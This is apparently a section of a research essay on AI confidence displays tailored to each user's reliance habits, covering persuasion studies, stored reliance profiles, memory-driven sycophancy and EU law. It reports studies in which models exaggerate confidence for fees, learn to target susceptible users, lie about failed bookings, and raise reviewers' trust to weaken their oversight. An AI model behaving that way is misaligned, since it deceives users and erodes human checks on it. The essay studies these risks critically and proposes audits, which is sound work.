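Consent to probe questions can be simpler. Doctors could agree to a certain number of planted errors a year without knowing which recommendations were false, much as people playing a game accept that their opponents may try to trick them. They might then check the AI's advice more carefully than usual. This would make the probes a poorer measure of their ordinary habits, but a hospital that mainly wants careful doctors would welcome the extra checking.

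### Whether disclosure removes the effect

Designers may worry that a tailored display will stop working once users know about it. The usual reason, described in *Cueing healthier alternatives for take-away*, a field experiment on food choices, is that people who learn the purpose of a nudge may feel manipulated and resist it.

Most of the evidence suggests that disclosing a nudge does not weaken it. *Defaults at Work* cites multiple studies in which disclosing a nudge's presence, mechanism or goal did not significantly reduce its effect. Disclosure did not change people's sense of autonomy either. Some studies have found advantages. *Transparent by choice* (Paunov, Vogel and colleagues, 2022) reports that people were more likely to go along with online defaults when the site disclosed them in advance. In *Public acceptance of default nudges to promote healthy and sustainable food choices*,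 telling shoppers about a pre-packed grocery cart substantially affected whether they found it acceptable.

Personalised messages can also remain more persuasive when people are warned about them. In *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, Carrella, Simchon and colleagues (2025) showed people a warning signal with political advertisements tailored to their personalities. The tailored advertisements kept their persuasive advantage.

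These results may not carry over to confidence figures. A default still saves effort when people know about it, and an advertisement written for extroverts can still appeal to an extrovert who knows why. But the effect of an altered figure depends on what the user thinks it means. If Boyd learns the rule and converts his 91% back to 80% each time, he undoes the correction. If he knows the rule but rarely converts, the higher figure may still work, as his clock does when he glances at it on the way out.

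A vague notice could be worse than either. If Boyd learns only that his figures are "personalised", he can't work out the AI's actual confidence from them, and he may start to doubt all the figures and the AI's good advice too.

The philosopher Alan Strudler describes one kind of manipulation as changing people's behaviour through a chain of events that works only because they are unaware of it. To test whether tailored confidence figures fit this description, researchers could tailor the figures to each user, explain the tailoring rule to a random half and compare the two groups' decisions. If the benefit disappeared among users who knew the rule, it depended on concealment.

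If the benefit survived, the display would pass Strudler's test. But a notice would be weak protection against a system that used the same method for worse ends, since the people whom Carrella and colleagues warned remained more open to the tailored advertisements. Users would also need a way to turn the tailoring off. If Boyd could switch his screen to 80% at any time, and left it at 91% because he made better diagnoses that way, he would be in much the same position as when he set his own clock.

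## Whether tailoring to individuals worsens the risk of belief management

An off switch helps Boyd only if he can tell what the system is steering him towards. So far that has been the truth, but another system could use the same method to steer him towards something else.

Belief management means choosing what to tell a person by its predicted effect on their belief. Showing Boyd 91% is belief management even though the designers want him to end up with a true belief, whereas showing everyone the AI's calibrated estimate is not, because the designers choose that figure for its accuracy. This raises the question of what else a hospital could do with a system that can produce the 91%, whether or not that figure is a lie.

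Economists study a related problem called Bayesian persuasion. *Information Design With Large Language Models* (2025) sets out the standard model, in which a sender knows the facts and a receiver has only a prior belief. The sender designs a rule for what to reveal, and the receiver then decides what to do. The sender can gain from this even if the receiver is perfectly rational and knows the rule.

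Suppose a vendor earns a fee whenever a doctor accepts a recommendation. The AI makes 100 recommendations, of which 60 are right, and the vendor knows which ones. One doctor, Ames, accepts any recommendation that is at least 60% likely to be right, while another, Boyd, wants at least 75%.

| Display | Ames accepts | Boyd accepts | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole truth | 60 | 60 | 0 |
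| Same for both: "75%" on the 60 right answers and 20 wrong ones, "0%" on the rest | 80 | 80 | 40 |
| Tailored: "60%" on everything for Ames, Boyd's as above | 100 | 80 | 60 |

Every figure in the table is calibrated, so a calibration check would not reveal a problem. The vendor gains 40 acceptances by blurring the display for both doctors, and another 20 by tailoring it to Ames. Tailoring makes the problem worse, but most of the vendor's gain comes from blurring.

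### The argument against tailoring

The argument that tailoring makes belief management worse has four premises:

1. Tailoring needs a model of how this person's beliefs respond to what they see.
2. That model selects what the system tells them.
3. The same model can serve any target belief.
4. Users have no shared display against which to check their own.

If all four are true, a hospital that tailors confidence displays to correct its doctors' errors also sets up most of what someone would need to manage those doctors' beliefs, and makes that misuse harder to notice.

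Designs that divide by a response slope need a model of belief. Srinivasan and Thomason's cut-offs do not need one, since they only choose between two ready-made explanations. The cut-offs would therefore be of limited use to someone who wanted Boyd to believe a particular falsehood.

Modiste, the tool that learns which form of help suits each user, has no model of belief either, but it would be easy to misuse. If a vendor scored decisions by whether the doctor accepted the advice, instead of whether the answer was right, Modiste would learn which display made Ames most likely to accept the advice.

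Redirecting a response slope is just as easy. The formula for the displayed figure becomes:

L(displayed confidence) = L(target belief) / k

If a vendor wanted both doctors to believe 95% instead of the AI's 80%, Boyd would see 99% and Ames 88%.

The slopes let a vendor who wants more acceptances make the smallest change that works, whereas without them the vendor could simply show everyone 99%. Suppose two doctors each accept a diagnosis once they believe it is 85% likely to be right, and the AI's estimate is 80%. Ames reads 80% as 89% and will accept the diagnosis without any change to the display. Boyd needs to see 95% to accept it. The vendor therefore alters only Boyd's figure, and anyone who inspects Ames's screen will find it accurate.

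### What personal information adds to persuasion

Experiments on persuasion by language models give some idea of how much tailoring to individuals adds, but their results differ. Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024), in *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, found that ChatGPT's messages had more influence when they matched the reader's psychological profile. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, found that GPT-4's political messages were persuasive, but no more so when tailored to the reader's personal attributes. In *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024), they said that this null result might be a lower bound, since they had tested only one model and one way of prompting it.

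In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025), 900 people had short debates against either another person or GPT-4. Some opponents received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. When GPT-4 had this information, the odds that participants agreed more with their opponent after the debate were 81% higher than against an uninformed human. When GPT-4 didn't have it, the odds were 22% higher, which was not a significant difference.

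The paper originally reported that GPT-4 was also significantly more persuasive with the information than without it. The *Author Correction* (2026) withdrew that claim because of a calculation error. The odds were 49% higher with the information, but the 95% interval runs from 3% lower to 128% higher (p = 0.07). The study shows that GPT-4 with the information beat human debaters, but it doesn't establish how much the information contributed.

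A much larger study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), found a small effect. It tested 19 models on 76,977 British adults. Giving the models information such as a person's starting opinion, the reasons for it and demographic details moved agreement by an extra 0.43 points on average on a 100-point scale, and no method of using this information added more than 1 point. Telling the model to rely on facts and evidence added 2.29 points compared with a basic instruction. The interval Salvi and colleagues reported is wide enough to include a small effect, so the two studies don't contradict each other.

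Hackenburg and colleagues also tested a nearly pure case of belief management. They used 56,283 conversations to train a model that predicts how far a reply will change someone's belief. At each turn, their system generated at least 12 replies and sent the one it predicted would change the person's belief most. This made open-source models 2.32 points more persuasive, about five times the average gain from personal information, but commercial models gained only 0.63 points. The predictor used the conversation so far, including what the person had said, but needed no profile of them. Across the study, the methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

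Personal information mattered more in an investment task. In the main experiment of *Annie, Are You Okay?*, 240 people ranked three pharmaceutical companies as long-term investments, discussed them with GPT-5.4 and ranked them again. The market data supported several rankings. The researchers assigned the AI one of the six rankings to argue for in advance, regardless of the person's circumstances. For half the participants, the AI tied its arguments to their values and to facts such as their age, job and income. Separately, it matched its style to the personality of half the participants.

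Among people given arguments that drew on their lives, 59.2% changed their ranking, compared with 35.0% of the others. The personal arguments also about doubled the odds of a larger move towards the AI's ranking. Matching the style had no significant effect after correction for multiple tests. People said they felt more influenced by the personal arguments. But their ratings of the AI's quality, correctness and trustworthiness did not detectably change, so a company that relied on satisfaction surveys would have missed the effect.

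This result supports the premise that one model of a person can be used for any target, because the AI used the same kinds of personal facts to argue for whichever ranking it had. It is weaker evidence about belief, because participants' ratings of how likely they were to invest in each company shifted towards the AI's ranking by almost the same amount with personal arguments (27.6 points) as without (27.4). Adding personal facts may have swayed close decisions without much changing what people thought of the companies. Age and income directly affect how much risk an investor should take, which may be why they mattered more here than in political debates.

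Tailoring to an inaccurate profile can work worse than not tailoring at all. In both studies in *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026), donation appeals written for the wrong person did worse than generic ones, while correctly fitted appeals beat generic ones in only one study.

Personalisation also seems to have less effect when the AI isn't arguing for a position. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people discussed relationships with a chatbot on five consecutive days. Some versions of the chatbot remembered earlier conversations or had a summary of the person's answers to a long questionnaire. On the last day, participants saw the AI's suggestions for unusual uses of a household object, some of them impossible. People with a personalised chatbot did not accept significantly more of the impossible suggestions. Those whose chatbot remembered earlier conversations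 accepted slightly more of the plausible ones, but this result was exploratory.

The model's reward may matter more than its profile of the user. In *The Confidence Game*, the model that misreported its confidence earned a fee whenever the user handed it a task, which gave it a reason to mislead. It reported high confidence on 56% of the tasks it would probably fail. It exaggerated more often when the researchers described a user who considered it honest and capable.

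None of these experiments tailored a confidence display. A system that did so would have a record of how each user had responded to earlier advice, which is more relevant than their age or politics. Pred-RC used this kind of record to predict people's choices. The persuasion studies may therefore understate how much a reliance record could add.

*Sensed but Not Told* (Wei, Qu and colleagues, 2026) reports a small experiment on whether a chatbot could make use of people's reactions. Twenty-four people in virtual-reality headsets each argued with the chatbot four times. In half of the conversations, the chatbot received data on their heart rate and pupil size. Participants' opinions moved toward the chatbot's position in 53% of those conversations and 26% of the others. The researchers told participants about the sensing halfway through, but not which replies the chatbot had adapted. There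 was no clear evidence that the effect on their opinions then shrank.

However, the chatbot also had instructions to infer the person's state and adjust its tone, but only in conversations where it had their heart rate data. Those instructions could explain some of the difference. Giving it the same instructions with another person's heart rate would have tested whether the data mattered.

### Targeting a susceptible minority

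An average effect can be small even when the effect on a few people is large. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a small language model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, a therapy chatbot talked to users who wanted to do something harmful, such as misuse drugs. Most users rewarded good advice, but some rewarded encouragement. Even when only 2% rewarded encouragement, the model learned to recognise those users from their descriptions and encourage them, while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

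A simplified example shows why 2% is enough. Suppose each user gives 1 point for a reply they like and 0 for one they don't. Giving everyone good advice scores 0.98 on average, giving everyone encouragement scores 0.02, and giving each user the kind of reply they like scores 1.00. A model that couldn't tell the users apart would do best by giving everyone good advice, so the harmful behaviour raises the model's score only when it has information about individuals.

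Standard tests for flattery and toxicity did not detect the change. With 2% of users susceptible, the trained model scored the same as before training. Mixing in extra safety training improved some models' scores but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour. In a booking task, the researchers used another model to filter harmful conversations out of the training data. The assistant stopped lying about failed bookings but learned to talk users out of booking instead.

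Williams and colleagues simulated the users and decided in advance what the susceptible ones would reward. The experiment shows that ordinary training can produce targeting without anyone asking for it, but not how often this happens with real people. A confidence display trained on doctors' approval could similarly stay accurate for those who check the advice and become misleading for those who, like Ames, usually accept it.

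### Teachers, doctors and a common display

Defenders of tailoring can point out that good teachers and doctors also adjust to their listeners. A teacher picks an easier example for a struggling pupil, and a doctor explains a risk differently to a nurse than to a frightened child. Few people object to this, even though it means predicting how the listener will respond.

These habits support tailoring explanations more than figures. If a surgeon told nervous patients that an operation succeeds 95% of the time and told calm patients 80%, we wouldn't call it good teaching. *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human-AI Decision-Making* (2026) describes a system closer to the teacher, in which an algorithm uses a model of how people form beliefs to choose which features of a case to highlight. It can highlight only features the case really has, so the reader can check each one, even if the selection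 is lopsided.

Tailoring also has an advantage over applying a single correction to everyone, which changes the figure even for people who read it correctly. Suppose most doctors at a hospital discount the AI's figures, so the average response slope is 0.8. A single correction would show every doctor 85% when the AI's estimate is 80%. The table adds a doctor called Cole, who takes figures at face value.

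| Doctor | Response slope | Belief with no correction | Belief with one correction for all | Belief with tailoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boyd | 0.6 | 70% | 74% | 80% |
| Cole | 1 | 80% | 85% | 80% |
| Ames | 1.5 | 89% | 93% | 80% |

The common correction helps Boyd a little and makes the other two doctors less accurate. Tailoring gives all three the right belief, and Cole sees the AI's own estimate. This is a good reason to prefer tailoring if the system has accurate slopes and an honest target. If the target were 95%, tailoring would give all three doctors that false belief with the same precision.

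### Checking a tailored display

Users can discover a false figure more easily when they all see the same display, because they can pool their results. Boyd would need about 60 results to be reasonably sure that his 91% was too high, but ten doctors who saw the same figures would need only about six each. If the figures were tailored, the doctors would first have to know how the system had altered each doctor's screen.

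Averaging across doctors can also hide the alterations. If half the doctors see 72% and the other half see 91%, the average displayed figure is 81.5%, close to the AI's true accuracy of 80%. An inspector who checked calibration only across the whole hospital could conclude that the display was accurate.

Tailoring is easier to spot in one respect, because Ames's and Boyd's screens show different figures. If a common display showed both of them a false 91%, the match might reassure them.

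Logs can replace some of the lost checks. For each diagnosis, the system could record the AI's estimate, the displayed figure and the user's estimated slope. An auditor could multiply the log-odds of the displayed figure by the slope to recover the target. A displayed 91% and a slope of 0.6 give a target of 80%. If Boyd's screen had shown 98%, the target would have been 91%, and the vendor would have to explain why it was that high.

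This check works only if the recorded slope is accurate. If Boyd takes figures at face value, a vendor could still record his slope as 0.6 and pass off 91% as an honest correction. The auditor would need to measure the slope independently, for instance by asking some doctors how likely they think a diagnosis is after seeing the figure.

A language model that chooses its own words has no formula for an auditor to reverse, but the auditor could give it the same case with different user profiles and compare the answers. Williams and colleagues did this with two users who differed only in character, and the trained model answered them very differently. The auditor has to include the right profiles, though, because a model that targets 2% of users will look harmless when tested on most of the others.

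Users could also have an independent adviser. Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Wardens*, tested this with 120 people who made decisions such as whom to hire and which fund to invest in. When the AI had a hidden goal, people made the decision that served it 65.4% of the time. When a second, weaker model monitored the conversation and privately warned the user about signs of manipulation, the rate fell to 30.4%. With the warnings, people also followed honest AIs' good recommendations 8.6 percentage points less often.

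The same experiment gave personality profiles to the manipulative AI in some conversations. The profiles did not significantly help the AI, but the estimates ranged from a 19-point fall to a 20-point rise across the four tasks, so the study was too small to show whether they help. A warden that reads only the conversation couldn't detect an altered confidence figure, because it would need access to the AI's own estimate.

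### When the user is the AI's overseer

Tailoring carries a different risk when the user's job is to check the AI. Suppose a hospital's AI drafts treatment plans that take effect only if Boyd approves them. He rejects many of them, so the system classifies him as under-relying on the AI and shows him higher confidence.

Whether this corrects an error depends on which plans he rejects. Suppose 100 of 1,000 plans are flawed and Boyd rejects 300. He might be rejecting plans almost at random, or be good at spotting flaws but overcautious. In either case, suppose the higher figures halve his rejections of both sound and flawed plans.

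| Plans per 1,000 | Random rejections: before and after | Informed rejections: before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Sound plans rejected | 270, then 135 | 220, then 110 |
| Flawed plans rejected | 30, then 15 | 80, then 40 |
| Flawed plans approved | 70, then 85 | 20, then 60 |

If his rejections were random, the change saves 135 sound plans and lets through 15 more flawed ones. That mostly corrects an error and is worthwhile unless a flawed plan does more than nine times as much harm as losing a sound one. If his rejections were informed, the number of flawed plans that reach patients triples, and the system has removed much of the check he provided.

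Boyd rejects 30% of plans in both cases, so the system can't distinguish the cases by his rejection rate. Even when he is informed, he rejects more sound plans than flawed ones, so he looks like someone who under-relies on the AI.

The record of approved plans makes this worse. *The Confidence Game* points out that users learn whether the AI would have succeeded at a task only if they delegate it. Similarly, the hospital sees what happens to the patients whose plans Boyd approves, but not what would have happened under the plans he rejects. If he rejects plans at random, 90% of the approved ones are sound, compared with 97% if he is good at spotting flaws. So the better he is at spotting flaws, the more reliable the AI appears and the more unreasonable his rejections look.

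An outside inspector would need a random sample of the rejected plans to tell whether Boyd's rejections are random or informed. Independent doctors could judge the plans without seeing the AI's confidence. In a sample of 100, they should find about 10 flawed plans if his rejections are random and about 27 if they are informed. The inspector could also plant known flaws, as in a reliance drill, and compare how many Boyd catches when he sees the AI's own figures and when he sees the raised ones. If he catches 80% with the AI's own figures and 40% with the raised ones, the raised figures are weakening his oversight.

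The inspector should also look at how the system treats lenient reviewers. A system meant to improve judgement would lower the figures for someone who approves nearly everything. If it raises them for strict reviewers and leaves lenient ones alone, it is pushing everyone towards approval. That would be especially worrying if the AI's training rewards it for approved plans, because the AI would then benefit from the display's influence on its reviewers.

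Hiding reviewers' profiles from the AI under review would reduce this risk. Williams and colleagues note that a model in training usually has no information about the person who will rate its answers, so it can learn only tricks that work on raters in general. If the model had access to Boyd's reliance profile, it could learn tricks that work on him specifically.

The hospital could also correct for Boyd's strictness without changing what he sees. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) proposes modelling what evaluators believe about an AI's behaviour to interpret their feedback correctly. With this approach, if independent reviews showed that many of the plans Boyd rejected were sound, the developers could give his rejections less weight when they train the AI. He would still see the AI's own estimate, and his rejection would still stop the plan.

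## Reliance profiles kept across sessions

The developers would have to keep a record of Boyd's rejections to give them less weight. The alien-patient program didn't need one, because it estimated each person's over-reliance during a 20-minute shift and didn't use the estimate afterward. A reliance profile lasts longer and is stored in an assistant's memory or an employer's system.

Suppose a nurse works with an AI that recommends which patients a doctor should see at once. In the ninth hour of a night shift, she follows wrong advice on two probe questions, and the system labels her an overrelier. If the system deletes the estimate after each session, the label disappears when she logs off. If the hospital stores it, the system hides uncertain recommendations from her on her next shift, even though she is then working in the afternoon on another ward.

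### What storage adds

If Dunn works 150 shifts a year and the system tests her twice in each, it gives her 300 deliberately false recommendations. If the system kept its estimate of her reliance between shifts, it could test her far less often. It could also combine results across shifts to measure her reliance properly, which takes about 70 tests, or 35 shifts at two tests per shift.

A long record can also show slow changes. Suppose Dunn follows 12 of 40 wrong recommendations in her first 20 shifts with the AI and 24 of 40 in 20 shifts a year later. Luck alone would produce a difference that large less than 1% of the time. A system that started afresh each shift would have only two results to use and could never detect the change.

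The third benefit is that tailoring can start with the first patient. In the alien-patient experiment, the second probe was the seventh question, so a session-only system with the same schedule would leave the first seven recommendations of every shift untailored. On a ward where Dunn sees 20 recommendations a shift, that is about a third.

### How a stored label goes wrong

All three benefits depend on the old measurement still describing Dunn. The best evidence that over-reliance is stable comes from single sessions, and Swaroop and colleagues suspect over-reliance varies with the task and how a person feels that day. They expect a system would have to relearn the habit whenever someone starts a new task.

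Suppose Dunn follows 60% of wrong advice late in a night shift and 20% during the day. She would fail both probes 36% of the time at night and 4% during the day. The label therefore describes her behavior at night, and on Tuesday afternoon the system hides advice that she would have checked. Pooling her results doesn't help much, because the average of 40% describes neither kind of shift. The hospital could store the hour and the task with each result, but then it would need enough probes for every combination of hour and task.

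The system could also give old evidence less weight over time. With the uniform prior used earlier, failing both probes gives an estimated rate of 75%. If each result loses half its weight every month, the estimate falls to 67% after one month, 60% after two and 56% after three, so the system gradually returns to treating Dunn as a new user.

Fading is too slow when the vendor updates the AI. Suppose Dunn alone makes the right call for 80% of patients, and the old AI was right for 70%. Always following it would have lowered her accuracy by 10 percentage points. If the new version is right for 95%, the same habit raises her accuracy by 15 points and no longer needs correcting. A label should therefore record which version of the AI it was based on and expire when that version is replaced.

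The most awkward failure occurs because the label changes which recommendations the user sees. Suppose the AI makes 100 recommendations. It is certain about 80, all of them right, and uncertain about 20, half of them right. By now Dunn has become careful. With an ordinary display, she would accept 92: the 80 certain ones, the 10 uncertain ones that are right, and 2 of the 10 that are wrong. But the label hides the uncertain ones, so she sees only the other 80 and accepts them all. A program that tracks acceptance would record a rise from 92% to 100% and count this as a sign that she was getting worse.

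Warnings cause a different confusion. Suppose the system shows Dunn all the advice but warns her whenever the AI is uncertain, and she now follows 30% of the wrong advice. That result has at least two explanations.

| Explanation | Wrong advice followed with warnings | Wrong advice followed without warnings |
|---|---|---|
| The habit remains and the warnings work | 30% | 60% |
| The habit has gone and the warnings do nothing | 30% | 30% |

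If Dunn always gets warnings, the system collects data only for the first column, where the two explanations predict the same result. If the first explanation is true and the system removes the label because 30% looks healthy, her rate goes back to 60% and the label returns.

### Trials without the label

To tell these cases apart, the system has to ignore the label now and then. It could show Dunn the ordinary display for a random 1 in 20 recommendations and compare her behaviour on those with her behaviour on the rest. The choice has to be random, because if the system dropped the warnings only for easy patients, any difference in her behaviour could be due to the patients rather than the missing warnings.

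These trials use the AI's own mistakes, so they don't require false advice, but they are slow enough that the vendor may update the AI again before one finishes. If Dunn sees 40 recommendations a shift, two of them untailored, and one in five of the untailored ones is wrong, she will see 20 wrong untailored ones in 50 shifts, or about four months. Twenty would be enough to tell a rate of 60% from one of 30% about nine times in ten, provided the hospital later finds out which recommendations were wrong.

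Pooling data from nurses with the same label is faster. Thirty such nurses would together see more than 20 wrong untailored recommendations in two shifts each. The hospital could then check whether the label still describes the group, but not whether it still describes Dunn.

During an untailored trial, a clinician also decides about a real patient without a safeguard that the system predicts she will need. The hospital can reply that she sees the same screen as colleagues who have no reliance label. That defence is reasonable on an ordinary ward but weaker where a single missed error could kill someone.

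### What current assistants remember

The big general-purpose assistants already keep profiles of their users, although for other purposes. OpenAI's *Dreaming*, published in June 2026, describes a background process that combines many of a person's chats into a summary and revises it over time. OpenAI judges the result by whether ChatGPT carries useful context forward, follows the person's preferences and stays up to date. Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* describes memory that Claude saves topic by topic during a chat.

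| Assistant | What it may keep | How users correct it | What an employer can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Details from chats, files and connected apps | Edit the summary, delete memories and their sources | Manage memory settings and permissions |
| Claude | Topics such as a person's role, projects and working style | Read, edit or delete each topic | Turn memory on or off, export entries |
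| Microsoft 365 Copilot | Inferred details such as job role, common tasks and skills to improve | Delete memories | Search, export and delete them |
| Gemini | Details from past chats and connected Google apps | Delete the chats and disconnect the app | Nothing, as work accounts can't use the feature |

None of the four companies documents keeping a record of how much people rely on or trust its assistant, but their documentation doesn't rule one out. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, the summary may leave out details, and the list of sources under an answer may not include everything that shaped it.

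A general memory feature can also record reliance habits without being designed to. The programmer Simon Willison described a prompt that made ChatGPT print the summary it was then adding to each new chat. The output, which he posted as simonw (2025), included a note that he often cross-checks information and asks for other sources. It also classed 30 of his last 121 messages as good interactions and 9 as bad. A note on whether someone checks answers is a crude reliance profile. However, the output is the model's own account of its instructions and predates the 2026 memory system, so it shows only what such a profile could contain.

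Employers' access to what an assistant remembers about their employees varies by provider. Microsoft keeps Copilot's memories in a hidden folder of the employee's mailbox, where administrators can search for them with the tools they use for legal requests. Administrators can't restrict what kind of information Copilot remembers, and Copilot keeps no audit log of memory activity. On Anthropic's company accounts, the account owner can't open an employee's memories directly, but standard data exports include them.

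Hospitals face tighter limits on memory. In the healthcare version of ChatGPT, the newer memory is off by default, and OpenAI tells customers not to enter patients' health information when using it. Anthropic doesn't offer memory to organisations with agreements under HIPAA, the US health privacy law. Dunn's profile would therefore more likely be stored in the hospital's own software.

Users can also move a profile from one assistant to another. Google's *Make the switch* explains how to have another company's assistant summarise a person's preferences and paste the summary into Gemini. If Dunn's summary included a tendency to accept advice, Gemini would receive a judgement based on Dunn's use of a different AI, without the evidence behind it.

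### Memory and agreement

Stored profiles can change the advice as well as how it is displayed. Several recent studies have tested whether memory makes language models more sycophantic, or more likely to tell users what they want to hear.

*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025) is the study closest to ordinary use. For two weeks, 38 people used a chatbot for their everyday questions, asking an average of 90 each. The researchers then had five models give advice on personal dilemmas, with and without this history, and had another model judge whether each answer was too agreeable. A memory profile distilled from the history increased overly agreeable answers by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% for GPT 4.1 Mini. It made no significant difference for GPT 5.1 or Llama 4 Scout.

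Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, gave 14 models 3,298 messages from invented users and counted only agreement with claims that the model should have challenged. Placing a one-paragraph profile of the user just before the message raised the rate of such agreement by about 7 percentage points on average. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. Someone else's profile made little difference, so the cause was the match with the user rather than the extra text. The effect was at most about half as large when a long conversation separated the profile from the message.

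The information a memory system omits may matter as much as the information it keeps. In *Recalling Too Well*, Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026) simulated conversations in which a user voiced a misconception, then asked models a related question. They measured how often a model gave the wrong answer suggested by the misconception when it would otherwise have answered correctly. On moral questions, GPT-5.2 did this 5.7% of the time when given the whole conversation, but between 18% and 41% of the time with three commercial memory systems, which store short extracts. On science questions, the rate rose only from 1.1% to between 2.6% and 3.7%.

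The researchers' main explanation is that the extracts keep the user's claim but drop the assistant's objection to it. If Dunn once told an assistant that a slight fever after surgery is never urgent, and it corrected her, the memory might keep only her claim.

Agreement of this kind would also spoil the measurement of reliance, which depends on disagreements. An assistant that has learned Dunn's opinions will disagree with her less often, leaving less evidence about her habits. Some of the missing disagreements will be ones where she was wrong and needed to be told.

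None of the three studies tested a profile stating that the user over-relies. Such a note might make a model either more careful or less careful with Dunn. *The Confidence Game* gives some reason to worry, because the model it tested exaggerated its confidence more often to users described as trusting it.

### Staff appraisal, liability and advertising

The hospital's list of overreliers is badly suited to staff reviews, though a manager may want to use it for them. A label relative to the group, like the one in the alien-patient study, always applies to half the staff. A fixed standard would be fairer but still unreliable with so few probes. Suppose the hospital reprimands anyone who fails both of two probes. Of 200 nurses who each follow 30% of wrong advice, about 18 will fail both by chance. A nurse who follows 60% has a 64% chance of avoiding a reprimand.

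Using reliance profiles to appraise staff also changes what the profiles measure. If a nurse knows that accepting a planted error will count against her but rejecting good advice won't, she has a reason to reject more of the AI's advice, good or bad. That would improve her profile but may harm her patients. To avoid this, a hospital would have to count rejections of good advice as well, or keep the profiles from managers.

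After a harmful error, lawyers on every side would want the profile. Suppose Dunn follows a wrong recommendation and a patient dies. The vendor could use the label to blame her. The patient's family could use it against the hospital, which had evidence that she over-relied and let her carry on. The hospital would be in the worst position if the error happened on an untailored trial, where the system had deliberately removed her warning. It would need to show that it had planned the trials openly and reviewed their risk. A new EU directive on product liability covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product and lets courts order manufacturers to disclose evidence, so a vendor's logs could also end up in court.

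A person who usually accepts recommendations is a good prospect for advertisers. OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT* says that the company may use memories and past chats to choose advertisements for users of its free and cheapest plans, unless they have turned personalised advertising off. The choice also depends partly on the advertisements' expected outcomes. Advertisers don't see the memories or influence ChatGPT's answers, and no advertisements appear near health conversations. Nothing in OpenAI's documentation suggests that it scores people by how readily they take advice. But a system trained on clicks could learn which memories predict who will readily accept recommendations, even if no one designed it to, much as the models trained on thumbs-up ratings learned to find susceptible users.

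### European law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in force since 2018, clearly covers reliance profiles. It defines profiling as automated processing that evaluates personal aspects of someone, such as performance at work, reliability or behaviour. A hospital must therefore have a legal basis for Dunn's profile, tell her about it, keep it accurate and delete it when it is no longer needed. If the hospital collects the profile to improve a display, it can't freely reuse it for an incompatible purpose, so quietly using it for staff appraisal would be hard to defend. Consent is a doubtful legal basis at work because an employee can't easily refuse her employer, and consenting to an altered confidence figure raises further problems.

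Dunn can ask for a copy of the profile and have errors corrected. Errors are harder to define in an inference than in the spelling of a name. The hospital's record that she failed two probes on a certain night can be accurate even if the label "overrelier", which is a prediction, no longer holds. She also has an absolute right to stop anyone using her personal data for direct marketing, including profiling for that purpose.

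Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to decisions made solely by automated means that have legal or similarly significant effects, with exceptions for contracts, specific laws and explicit consent. Cutting Dunn's shifts because of her score could be significant enough, though hiding one recommendation from her probably isn't. The article may still apply if a manager signs off on the decision, because the EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if someone else relies heavily on it.

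The EU AI Act adds rules about the software, and they apply at different times. Its ban on manipulation has applied since February 2025, and *Digital Omnibus on AI* explains that the July 2026 amendments did not roll back any rules already in force.

| Provision | What it means for a reliance profile | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on manipulative or deceptive techniques | Prohibits a display that distorts decisions and is likely to cause significant harm | 2 February 2025 |
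| High-risk rules for employment software | Cover a profile used to evaluate staff | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk rules for AI in regulated products | Cover many medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

The ban applies only if a technique materially distorts someone's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, and leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made. The technique must also cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. The harm can fall on someone else, such as a patient, and the effect need not be intended. A secretly altered figure could meet the first conditions, but if it improved Dunn's decisions, it would probably not meet the harm condition. A display that pushed her towards a vendor's product to her patients' detriment would be much closer to being banned.

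The July amendments introduced the later dates. Without them, the rules for software used in employment would have applied from August 2026, according to the National Law Review. Leaseurope, a leasing industry trade association, gives the new date for AI embedded in products. The employment rules cover systems that monitor and evaluate workers' performance and behaviour. The Act exempts some minor uses from its high-risk rules, but never when the software profiles people. Employers must tell workers before using a high-risk system on them.

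Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's output automatically. It doesn't require anyone to measure that tendency in a particular nurse. Secretly lowering Dunn's figures wouldn't satisfy the article, because she would rely on the AI less without becoming any more aware of automation bias. Telling her that she followed both of the night's false recommendations would fit the article better. Overseers must also be able to disregard or override the output, which is a reason to be wary of raising the figures for a sceptic like Boyd.

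### Showing users their profile

Consumer assistants already let people inspect some of what the system has inferred about them, but this doesn't guarantee that the inferences are accurate. When Jain and colleagues had models guess participants' political views from two weeks of their chats, the participants judged Claude 4 Sonnet's understanding somewhat accurate in 45% of cases and GPT 4.1 Mini's in 71%. The models' political explanations echoed participants' own views more when the models had guessed those views correctly, so correcting a mistaken profile may make an assistant more flattering.

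Chen, Wu and colleagues built a more direct display in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (2024). They found that the internal activity of an open-source language model carried information about the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. Their dashboard showed guesses about these four traits, but not about reliance, beside the chat. The guesses updated during the conversation, and the user could alter them. People who tried the dashboard liked seeing the guesses, used them to expose biased answers and felt more in control.

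Corrections can work well when they reach the memory. In simulations by Bensal and colleagues, an assistant using the memory system Mem0 adopted the user's moral mistake 42.1% of the time when the user had held on to it despite the assistant's objections, and 6.9% of the time when the user had admitted the error. The assistant's own objections made almost no difference with Mem0, so the user had to make the correction.

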